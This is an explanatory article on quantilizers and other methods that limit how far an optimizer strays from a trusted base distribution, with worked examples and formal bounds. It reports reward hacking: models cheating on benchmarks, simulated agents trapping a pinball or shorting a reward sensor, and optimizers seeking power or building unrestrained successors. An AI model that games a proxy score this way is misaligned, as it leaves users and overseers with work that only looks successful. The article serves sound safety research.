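# Restricting optimization to what a trusted distribution finds plausible

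## The pattern and the problem it answers

Restricting optimization to what a trusted distribution finds plausible is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for pursuing a high score without trusting the score completely. The system searches for the highest-scoring option, but it either considers only options that a trusted source of behaviour was already reasonably likely to produce, or penalizes options for departing from them. One example is a text generator that never picks a word its own model rates as very improbable. Another is a treatment policy learned from hospital records that keeps to treatments doctors in those records gave.

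These methods exist because scores are nearly always stand-ins for something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives familiar cases, such as developers using user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a stand-in for working code. A measurable objective that only approximates what people want is a *proxy score*. *Reward hacking* means obtaining a high proxy score in a way that defeats its purpose. One of Rogero's older examples is a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. In a newer one, from June 2026, the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety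 tests, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical feedback, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A *reward* is the number the system receives for an action or a finished output. When a task takes many steps, the system tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, usually giving later ones less weight. In practice, the reward is almost always a proxy score.

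### Why strong optimization goes wrong

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This covers several different mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, uses Garrabrant's earlier taxonomy of four.

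*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, then selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, so the chosen option turns out slightly worse than its proxy value suggests. Someone who drafts a basketball team by height alone will get better players than someone who drafts at random, but worse ones than the heights suggest. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own aims manipulates the proxy.

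The most important mechanism here is *extremal* Goodhart, in which the proxy tracks the goal well over the range people have examined, but optimization moves outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world itself may behave differently at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge reads low when pushed past its design limits, so the relation between measured wind and damage changes when the wind is strongest. Demski and Garrabrant stress that there may be little warning, because the proxy can look perfectly sound under weak optimization.

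The optimizer ends up in the unreliable region for a systematic reason. People check a score on the options they commonly meet and fix the large errors they find, so the large errors that remain are mostly among options nobody has examined. The highest-scoring options will include some that are excellent and some whose scores are far too high. If the space of options is large and mostly unexamined, the overrated options can easily outnumber the excellent ones.

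*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example in which a treatment can have any strength between 0 and 1. Its true benefit rises linearly to a peak of *y* at strength 1 − ε, then falls linearly to zero at strength 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all strengths, fits a single straight line through the origin. For small ε the fit is excellent, with a mean squared error of at most ε*y*²/3. But the fitted line never turns down, so the optimizer chooses strength 1, where the model predicts a benefit of (1 − ε/2)*y* and the true benefit is zero. With ε = 0.01, the model is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range, yet the analyst expects 99.5% of the best achievable benefit and gets none.

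The same thing happens at a realistic scale. Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities under conditions in which no assignment could beat a random one. A standard model-based method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

Language models are another case. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then optimize the language model against those predictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will produce answers well past the length at which that stops being true. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that strong optimization pushes a system towards outputs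 that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, and that superficial marks of quality dominate the scores of those outputs.

This failure is not inevitable. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on proxy rewards in many different small simulated environments and varied how far the proxy lay from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization grew stronger. The outcome depends heavily on how large the proxy's rare errors get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the proxy's error is independent of the goal and follows a normal distribution, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but still likely enough to matter, then among the top-scoring options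 a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and defines the strong form of the law as the case in which expected true value falls to its minimum as selection on the proxy tightens.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant must choose one of three plans. Each plan's base probability is how often a careful person would come up with it.

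| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.099999 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 100 | −1,000 |

The score is exactly right for every plan except the exploit. Someone who tested it on 10,000 plans drawn at random from the base would have about a 99% chance of never drawing the exploit, and would then reasonably conclude that the score was flawless. An agent that maximizes the score picks the exploit and loses 1,000.

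An agent could instead ignore the score and imitate the careful person. The average true value of its plans is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.099999 × 3 − 0.000001 × 1,000, or about 1.2. This is fairly safe, but it doesn't use the score, which correctly ranks good plans above ordinary ones.

If the agent instead maximizes the score only over plans with a base probability of at least 1 in 100,000, the exploit is excluded because its probability is a tenth of that. The best remaining plan is the good one, worth 3. This works without anyone knowing that the exploit is harmful, or even that it exists, because a careful person would almost never propose it.

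The numbers in the example above are favorable to the method. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a comparable example with three outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but a maximizer still chooses the worst of the three. A cutoff of 1 in 100,000 would not exclude that output, because the base produces it once in fifty tries. The method needs exploits to be less probable than the good options, with the cutoff between them. It also needs *coverage*, meaning that the base gives reasonable probability to the good options one hopes to find. In the earlier example, no cutoff would have found the good plan if the careful person had never thought of it.

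### Three parts, and several forms of the rule

Every method in this family has three parts: a base distribution, a proxy score, and a rule that ties the optimizer to the base.

The *base distribution* gives the probability of each action or output before any optimization. When used to choose actions, it is also a *base policy*. The *trusted policy* is the behaviour people rely on, such as that of a careful human, and the base distribution is often only a learned copy of it. Here *p*(*x*) is the base probability of option *x*, and π(*x*) is its probability after optimization.

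The simplest rule is a hard set of allowed options. One candidate is the *support* of the base, meaning all options with a probability above zero. This is usually useless for language models. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the standard formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities gives every permitted finite text a positive probability, however tiny. The support therefore includes the exploit in the example. A useful hard set needs a cutoff, and the options that pass it form the *plausibility set*.

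The cutoff can be absolute, *p*(*x*) ≥ *c*, or relative to the most likely option, *p*(*x*) ≥ α × max *p*, with α between 0 and 1. The choice matters when there are many options. If a million acceptable plans share the probability equally, each has a probability of one in a million, so an absolute cutoff of 1 in 100,000 rules out every plan, while a relative cutoff keeps them all.

A *ratio cap* limits how many times more likely any option can become than it was under the base: π(*x*) ≤ *k* × *p*(*x*) for every *x*. It doesn't forbid any option outright. With *k* = 10, the probability of the exploit can rise from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. Quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of the base distribution ranked by proxy score, satisfy such a cap.

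The last form of the rule uses a single number for the overall distance between the two distributions. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(π ‖ *p*) = Σ π(*x*) × ln( π(*x*) / *p*(*x*) )

This is the average log-ratio between the new and the base probability, taken under the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if π gives any probability to something outside the support of *p*. In the running example, moving all the probability onto the good plan gives a divergence of ln(1/0.099999), or about 2.3 nats, and moving it all onto the exploit gives ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

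A designer can set a *budget*, maximizing the average score subject to KL ≤ δ, or apply a *penalty*, maximizing the average score minus β × KL, where β is the amount subtracted per nat. Wang and colleagues give the penalty version as the standard objective for training language models on human feedback. Unlike a hard set, a penalty allows any finite distance if the score is high enough.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that restraint can make a flawed proxy useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also proves that, however little information people convey, there is some proxy with which an agent softly constrained to stay close to a base distribution does better than the status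 quo. This second result shows only that such a proxy exists, so it doesn't guarantee that the proxy a developer has is one of them.

### Three errors the rule may contain

All these rules roughly amount to "stay near the base", but designers use them against different errors. The following sections identify which error each method addresses, because a method that protects against one error may not protect against another.

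With a *wrong objective*, the score accurately measures the wrong thing, as it did when the boat collected the power-ups, so more data about the score cannot help. Staying near the base helps only if the harmful ways of scoring well are rare there, and Wahi shows with an exact calculation over five possible outputs that they can be common. When the proxy overrated two rare outputs, moderate optimization raised true quality from 0.31 to about 0.67, and stronger optimization then lowered it again. When the proxy overrated a worthless output that already had half the base probability, both of the more flexible optimization methods lowered true quality from the start. That output was the most likely of the five, so any plausibility cutoff that removed it would also have removed all the others.

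With a *wrong value estimate*, the objective is right, but an option's value is predicted from too little evidence or with too crude a model, as in the treatment example above. Better data and a more flexible model would fix this problem but not a wrong objective. Here the base distribution also shows where the evidence is, because the options that were common in the data are those whose values can be estimated reliably.

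The last error is the *wrong probability model*, in which the base distribution itself is wrong. A text generator, for example, may spread small amounts of probability over thousands of words that make no sense in context. There may be no separate proxy score in that case, and the cutoff removes the part of the distribution where the model's probabilities are least reliable. This error can undermine most other methods, because a learned copy of the careful human can give a dangerous action far more probability than the human would.

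The exploit in the running example could come from any of the three. Its score of 100 might accurately measure the wrong thing, or it might be an unreliable extrapolation about a plan unlike any in the data. The real careful person might never choose the exploit, in which case its one-in-a-million probability is an artefact of the copying.

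## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of trusted actions

In the running example, a cutoff worked because the exploit was much rarer than the good plan and the designer put the cutoff between them. A quantilizer uses a ratio cap instead of a cutoff, so nobody has to find the right place for one. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a 2016 workshop paper while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it.

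### The procedure

A quantilizer needs a base distribution *p*, a proxy score and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the options by proxy score, highest first, breaking ties arbitrarily.
2. Go down the list, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches *q*.
3. If the last option would take the total past *q*, count only the part of its probability that is needed.
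4. Divide each counted probability by *q*, so that they sum to 1, and sample one option.

With *q* = 1, a quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches ordinary maximization over the base's support. When there are too many options to list, an agent can approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 by drawing, say, 1,000 options from the base and choosing at random among the 10 with the highest scores.

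In the running example with *q* = 0.01, the exploit comes first in the ranking and contributes its whole base probability of 0.000001. The good plan fills the remaining 0.009999. Dividing by 0.01 gives the exploit a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the good plan a chance of 0.9999. The expected true value is 0.9999 × 3 − 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 2.9. Other values of *q* give very different results:

| *q* | Chance of the exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
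|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.01 | 2.90 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 3.97 | −7.03 |
| 0.000001 | certain | 100 | −1,000 |

The proxy score rises steadily down the table, while the true value peaks near *q* = 0.1 and then collapses. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a possibly sudden failure.

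A quantilizer can also work in some cases where a low cutoff fails. In the earlier example with three outputs, a low cutoff allowed the worst output, which had the highest reward. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses that output only 4% of the time, and its average true acceptability is 0.88, compared with about 0.74 for imitation and 0.4 for the maximizer.

### Why the hidden cost is limited

Let *C*(*x*) be the hidden cost of option *x*, meaning the amount by which its proxy score exceeds its true value, and suppose for now that this is never negative. Write *Q*(*x*) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses *x*. The procedure gives each option either *p*(*x*)/*q*, or less than that if it is the last one counted, or zero. Therefore *Q*(*x*) ≤ *p*(*x*)/*q* for every option, and

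Σ *Q*(*x*) × *C*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*x*) × *C*(*x*).

So the expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the base. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies it by at most 10, and a 0.01-quantilizer by at most 100. This holds whatever the hidden cost is and whichever actions carry it. In the running example, only the exploit has a hidden cost, which is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100. The expected hidden cost is 0.0011 under the base and 0.11 under the 0.01-quantilizer. This is exactly 100 times as much, so the bound cannot be tightened in general.

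Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy with this kind of protection. To get the highest average score without making any option more than 1/*q* times likelier, an agent should give the top-scoring option as much probability as this cap allows, then do the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This is the quantilizer's procedure. Any other distribution under the same cap moves probability from higher-scoring options to lower-scoring ones, or at best between options with equal scores. A looser cap wouldn't give the same protection, because if a strategy makes some option more than 1/*q* times likelier and all the hidden cost lies on that option, the expected cost rises by more than a factor of 1/*q*.

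Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates and proves these results, and points out that methods that look similar can lack the same protection. An agent that chooses the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human demonstrations takes that action with certainty. If actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, the base probability of any exact action is zero, so there is no limit on the hidden loss. The quantilizer's protection therefore depends on its randomness.

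### When the score can also be too low

The bound above assumes that the proxy never understates the true value. Carey's *robust reward problem* drops this assumption. True performance is the proxy score plus an unknown hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The agent also has a distribution of human demonstrations, in which the average hidden reward is at least −*h* for some known *h*. This condition reflects the idea that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then show them in the demonstrations. The problem is to find the strategy with the best worst-case performance over all hidden rewards that meet this condition.

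The answer depends on how good or bad the hidden reward could be:

| Possible hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *b* | Quantilizer | its average proxy score − *h*/*q* − *b*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Never below −*b* | Maximizer or imitator, whichever has the higher guarantee | highest proxy score − *b*, or average demonstrated score − *h* |
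| No limit either way | Imitator | average demonstrated score − *h* |

The guarantee for the quantilizer follows from the earlier proof, because *b* minus the hidden reward is a nonnegative cost. If *b* is zero, the guarantee is the proxy score minus *h*/*q*. A larger *b* weakens the guarantee, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset hidden harms in the average, so *h* may underestimate the harms.

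If the hidden reward is never below −*b*, a maximizer can lose at most *b*, so caution helps less. The worst-case reward of any strategy between imitation and maximization is a weighted average of the worst-case rewards of those two, so it can't exceed the better one.

Quantilizers do worst when an action's hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large. Suppose a nurse checks on patients while handing out pills, and the proxy score counts only the pills. The actions that hand out the most pills per hour may include no checks. A ratio cap limits how much more likely an action can become, but not how much less likely, so a quantilizer may stop doing the checks altogether. If the hidden benefit of the checks can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss, and any departure from imitation has this problem.

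Assuming that hidden rewards have an upper limit is reasonable for a narrow task with a well-understood best outcome, but much harder to justify for an open-ended task whose effects spread widely.

### Experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a strong optimizer could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right at each step. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to keep moving forward without falling, and the proxy was its average forward lean at the ankle, which correlated with good performance among human players. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, while the true score subtracted a penalty for time the ball spent between two bumpers, where a player can trap it and collect points indefinitely.

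Human players supplied 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each task, Carey trained one network to imitate all the runs and others to imitate only the runs with the best proxy scores, from the top half down to the top 1%. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy.

All three maximizers got high proxy scores and poor true scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger *q* did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore true only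 of Hopper if imitation counts as a baseline.

Video Pinball's poor result is odd because it was the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden reward had an upper limit and Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey says practice may fall short of the theory because the agent has only samples from the base distribution and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. Lack of data probably made both problems worse. The top 1% of Video Pinball's 380 runs is about four runs, compared with 38 for Hopper.

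Carey also notes that researchers working on planning independently reinvented the method in 2017. Their proxy was a plan's predicted performance in a learned model of the world. The proof doesn't depend on why the score is too high, so quantilizing can address a wrong value estimate as well as a wrong objective.

More recent systems use methods similar to quantilization. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tests robot controllers that draw 75 candidates and spread probability over several high-scoring ones instead of always taking the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this kind of selection for text. Unlike a quantilizer, neither method samples from a top fraction in proportion to the base distribution.

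### Repeated decisions

According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the caps multiply, and a harmful sequence of actions can become far more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

The agent could instead quantilize once, over plans for the whole run. This keeps the cap but loses most of the benefit. Suppose a careful person makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 10% chance of being excellent. The best 1% of that person's runs contain about 19 excellent decisions on average, compared with 10 in an ordinary run. Quantilizing each decision separately with *q* = 0.1 would make all 100 excellent.

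There is a better solution for a finite *Markov decision process*, a model with a limited number of states in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action. It assumes that the hidden penalty, like the reward, belongs to individual states and adds up over time. What matters then is how much time the agent spends in each state, not how likely each complete run is. Let *Z*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) be the share of time that policy π spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less, and let *Z*<sub>p</sub>(*s*) be the same for the base policy. Suppose the hidden penalty averages at most η under the base policy. In the worst case, all of it lies on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. With *R*(*s*) as the reward in state *s*, the value that π can guarantee is therefore

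Σ *Z*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) × *R*(*s*) − η × max<sub>s</sub> [ *Z*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) / *Z*<sub>p</sub>(*s*) ].

A *quantilal* policy is one that maximizes this quantity. It isn't just the top fraction of the base, because an agent can't distribute its time among states however it likes. For example, it may have to cross a corridor to reach a room. With the usual geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, at least one quantilal policy depends only on the current state. Such a policy can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so finding one isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random.

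This largely solves the problem for small, known environments. But the method requires the full list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. The state also has to record any harm that comes only from a certain combination of steps, which can make the number of states enormous.

### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) apply quantilization to agents whose reward signal is sometimes false. One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They first prove that the problem is hopeless without assumptions about the corruption. The robot can't rule out that the shower reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

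They then assume that at most *m* of the *N* states have false rewards, and that high rewards are common: for any threshold *t* between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − *t* of the states has a true reward of *t* or more. The agent must also be able to reach every state and stay there. Their quantilizing agent visits all the states, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least *t*, and remains in it. At least (1 − *t*)*N* states qualify, and at most *m* of them are corrupt, so the expected true reward per step is at least

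*t* × (1 − *m* / ((1 − *t*)*N*)).

The best threshold is *t* = 1 − √(*m*/*N*), which gives a reward of at least (1 − √(*m*/*N*))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step relative to the best policy. Under the same assumptions, ordinary reinforcement learning agents can lose nearly 1, the maximum possible loss. The base distribution is a uniform choice among states, not human demonstrations, and it works because good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

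Not every kind of randomness protects an agent from corrupt reward. If dozens of actions lead to the shower and only one leads to the kitchen, an agent that mostly takes the best-looking action and sometimes acts at random will still spend nearly all its time in the shower. Sampling among high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason, because they may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that chooses among policies that get their reward from different states, but they call it unsuitable for practical use.

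They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Most of the others were worth 0.1. After a million steps, a standard Q-learning agent averaged a true reward of about 0.01 to 0.03. The best quantilizing agents averaged 0.38 with one goal tile, 0.62 with two and 0.77 with four, though results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizing agent averaged only 0.05. Choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile would have given about 0.45, which suggests that the program only roughly matched the agent in the theorem. High rewards were also much rarer on this grid than the theorem assumes.

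### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

One objection is that a quantilizer amounts to a maximizer with only log₂(1/*q*) bits of choice, which is about 6.6 bits for *q* = 0.01 and about 20 bits for *q* = 1 in a million. In a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base, roughly one in every 1/*q* belongs to the top fraction *q*, so a maximizer that can output only a number needs about log₂(1/*q*) bits to pick one out. Conversely, if the base gives every plan with an *n*-bit description a probability of at least about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, a quantilizer with *q* near 2<sup>−*n*</sup> scores at least as well as the best of those plans. If this objection is right, quantilizing is no safer than restricting a superintelligent maximizer to very short messages, which few people would want to rely on alone.

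I think the first half of this argument is right, but the second half depends on the base.

The comparison assumes that short descriptions are common in the base, which is true of random computer programs but not of human behaviour. A harmful plan may be easy to describe and still be something a careful person would almost never do, so 20 bits of choice among a careful person's actions are much less dangerous than the same amount among arbitrary programs. The comparison still gives a useful sense of scale. The exploit in the running example is only about 20 bits away from the base, and at *q* = 1 in a million the quantilizer chooses it every time.

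Another objection is that quantilizers tend to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this tendency with Pac-Man. Going left means immediate death, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. For every assignment of scores that makes death the best outcome, swapping scores between outcomes gives two assignments that make survival the best. Most objectives therefore favour staying alive and keeping options open, which is a simple form of power. The paper proves that the same tendency holds for many kinds of decision-maker, including quantilizers.

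However, the proof for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, where every outcome is equally likely. It works by swapping scores between outcomes, but under a human base distribution those outcomes can have different probabilities, which the swap leaves unchanged. If a careful person would seize control of a power grid once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that person's behaviour does so at most once in ten million, whatever its objective. But people often seek money and influence in ordinary ways, and a quantilizer can make that behaviour up to 1/*q* times more common.

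The choice of base matters just as much for safety in general. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches. Three of its four settings are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth causes a crash and is worth 0. The proxy is right about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. With a uniform base and *q* = 0.5, a quantilizer causes a crash half the time and averages 0.45, which is worse than choosing at random. If the base is a signaller who causes a crash once in a million decisions, the same quantilizer causes one at most twice in a million.

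Cross and colleagues also prove a more general result about worlds that vary continuously. Suppose developers accept a proxy only if the probability that it differs from the true value by more than α is less than β, where values run from 0 to 1. However small α and β are, some proxy passes this test and still leads a strong enough optimizer to the worst possible state. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike at that state, but doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. The paper suggests quantilizers as a possible solution, and the 1/*q* bound shows why they might help. If the test samples come from the base distribution, the proxy's average overstatement is at most α + β under the base and therefore at most (α + β)/*q* under the quantilizer. With α = β = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer's bound is 0.02, wherever the spike is.

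### Hard tasks and the choice of *q*

For very hard tasks, there may be no value of *q* that is both useful and safe. Suppose the base would solve a problem once in a billion attempts. To succeed most of the time, a quantilizer needs *q* to be around one in a billion, but then any high-scoring harmful action with a similar base probability can also become likely. More generally, if the base succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *r*, a quantilizer with *q* = *s* could cause a disaster with probability up to *r*/*s*, so safety requires disasters to be much rarer than successes in the base. This is plausible for tasks that people already do fairly well, but much less so for tasks that nobody has managed.

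Even when a good *q* exists, it can be hard to find. The quantilizer mostly picks mediocre actions if *q* is too large and exploits if *q* is too small. If the only way to score highly is to do something harmful, no *q* gives good results, and the problem is the proxy itself. One alternative is to sample from all actions that score within, say, 10% of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only exploits, as in the running example, where the exploit would be the only plan left.

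Testing doesn't show which values of *q* are safe, because that depends on the hidden harm of rare actions. The tester in the running example almost certainly never encountered the exploit, so they would see no reason to avoid *q* = 0.0001, where the expected true value is −7.

Designers can sometimes make the task easier instead. For example, they could ask a machine for a single paperclip, give no extra credit for more, and leave steel and simple tools within reach. The machine would then have many safe ways to get the full score, so a fairly large *q* would be enough. Splitting a hard problem into steps that people can do also raises the chance of success at each step, but it brings back the problem of repeated decisions.

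Finally, a quantilizer might build or become something that isn't a quantilizer. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or creates new agents. MIRI replies that handing a decision to a maximizer is itself an action, so a quantilizer will rarely do it if it is rare in the base distribution. But how rare it is depends on who supplies that distribution. Programmers write and run optimizers every day, so a distribution copied from them may give that action quite a high probability.

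## How much protection each measure of closeness gives

A ratio cap keeps a quantilizer close to its base distribution, while a KL penalty usually does this for language models trained on human feedback. The two give very different protection against rare harms. Suppose a harmful event has probability *p* under the base distribution and *P* under a new policy that satisfies some limit on its distance from the base. We can compare the two measures by how large *P* can become when each is limited.

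The event can be a single action or a large group of outcomes, such as every possible way of crashing a train.

### Four limits on one event

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) answers questions of this kind in one step. It sorts outcomes into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't, and compares the distributions only on each group's total probability. Merging outcomes discards information, so it can't make two distributions look further apart. A policy that satisfies the limit on the full list of outcomes therefore also satisfies it on the two totals, and finding the largest possible *P* becomes a calculation with two numbers. A policy can reach this value by scaling the probabilities of all harmful outcomes up by one factor and those of all other outcomes down by another.

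The ratio cap is the easiest case. As with the quantilizer, a cap on each outcome also holds for any group of outcomes, so *P* ≤ *k* × *p*. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) apply this bound to copying by comparing a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. If the cap holds, the model is at most *k* times as likely as the safe one to produce something substantially similar to that work.

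The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of the same ratio under the new policy, minus 1:

χ²(π ‖ *p*) = Σ π(*x*) × ( π(*x*) / *p*(*x*) ) − 1

A limit on this average allows very large ratios for options that the new policy rarely chooses. An event whose probability rises from *p* to *P* has a ratio of *P*/*p* and happens with probability *P*, so it adds at least *P*²/*p* to the average. If the average can't exceed 100 and *p* is one in a million, *P* can't exceed √(100 × 0.000001), which is 1%. The exact bound is *P* ≤ *p* + √(*p*(1 − *p*) × χ²).

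KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, which grows much more slowly. With a budget of δ nats, the two totals must satisfy

*P* × ln(*P*/*p*) + (1 − *P*) × ln((1 − *P*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ δ.

The largest *P* has no simple formula, but an inequality from Liu and colleagues approximates it: *P* ≤ (δ + ln 2) / ln(1 + 1/*p*). The base probability *p* enters only through a logarithm, so making the event far rarer under the base helps very little.

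*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, so *P* is at most *p* plus the total variation.

The table shows the highest probability that each limit allows, with the working for an event that starts at one in a million.

| Limit | Working | Starting from 1 in a million | Starting from 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 100 | 100 × 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |
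| Chi-squared of 99 | 0.000001 + √(0.000001 × 0.999999 × 99) | about 1% | about 0.001% |
| KL of 1 nat | 0.095 × ln(95,000) + 0.905 × ln(0.905) ≈ 1 | about 9.5% | about 4.3% |
| KL of 10 nats | 0.763 × ln(763,000) + 0.237 × ln(0.237) ≈ 10 | about 76% | about 39% |
| Total variation of 0.1 | 0.000001 + 0.1 | about 10% | 10% |

If the event becomes a million times rarer under the base, the bound falls by a factor of a million with the ratio cap and a factor of a thousand with chi-squared. The bound only roughly halves with 1 nat of KL, and it stays almost the same with total variation.

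The exploit in the running example also starts with a probability of one in a million. An agent that maximizes its average proxy score gets an average true value of about 2.9 under the ratio cap, −6.5 under the chi-squared limit, −94 under a KL limit of 1 nat, −763 under a KL limit of 10 nats, and −99 under the total variation limit. Plain imitation gets 1.2.

### What an average can hide

The limits in the table are not equally strict, so part of the contrast comes from the numbers chosen. A fairer comparison derives all the limits from a single ratio cap, since a cap on the ratio also limits the KL divergence and related measures, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control*. A cap of 100 implies a chi-squared divergence of at most 99, a KL divergence of at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, and a total variation of at most 0.99. The cap itself guarantees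 that the one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most 0.01%. The implied chi-squared limit alone guarantees only a probability of at most about 1%, the KL limit about 38%, and the total variation limit about 99%.

KL gives such weak protection because it averages the log-ratio over everything the new policy does, and most of that behaviour can add almost nothing to the average. In the 1-nat case, the policy causes the harmful event 9.5% of the time, with a log-ratio of about 11.5 nats. The other 90.5% of the time, it behaves like the base with slightly scaled-down probabilities, and the log-ratio is about −0.1 nats, which brings the average to 1 nat. Vyas and colleagues prove that KL gives a bound much like the ratio cap's if the log-ratio stays close to its average nearly all the time, with an extra term for the chance that it doesn't. In this case, the log-ratio is far from its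 average 9.5% of the time, which is exactly when the harm happens.

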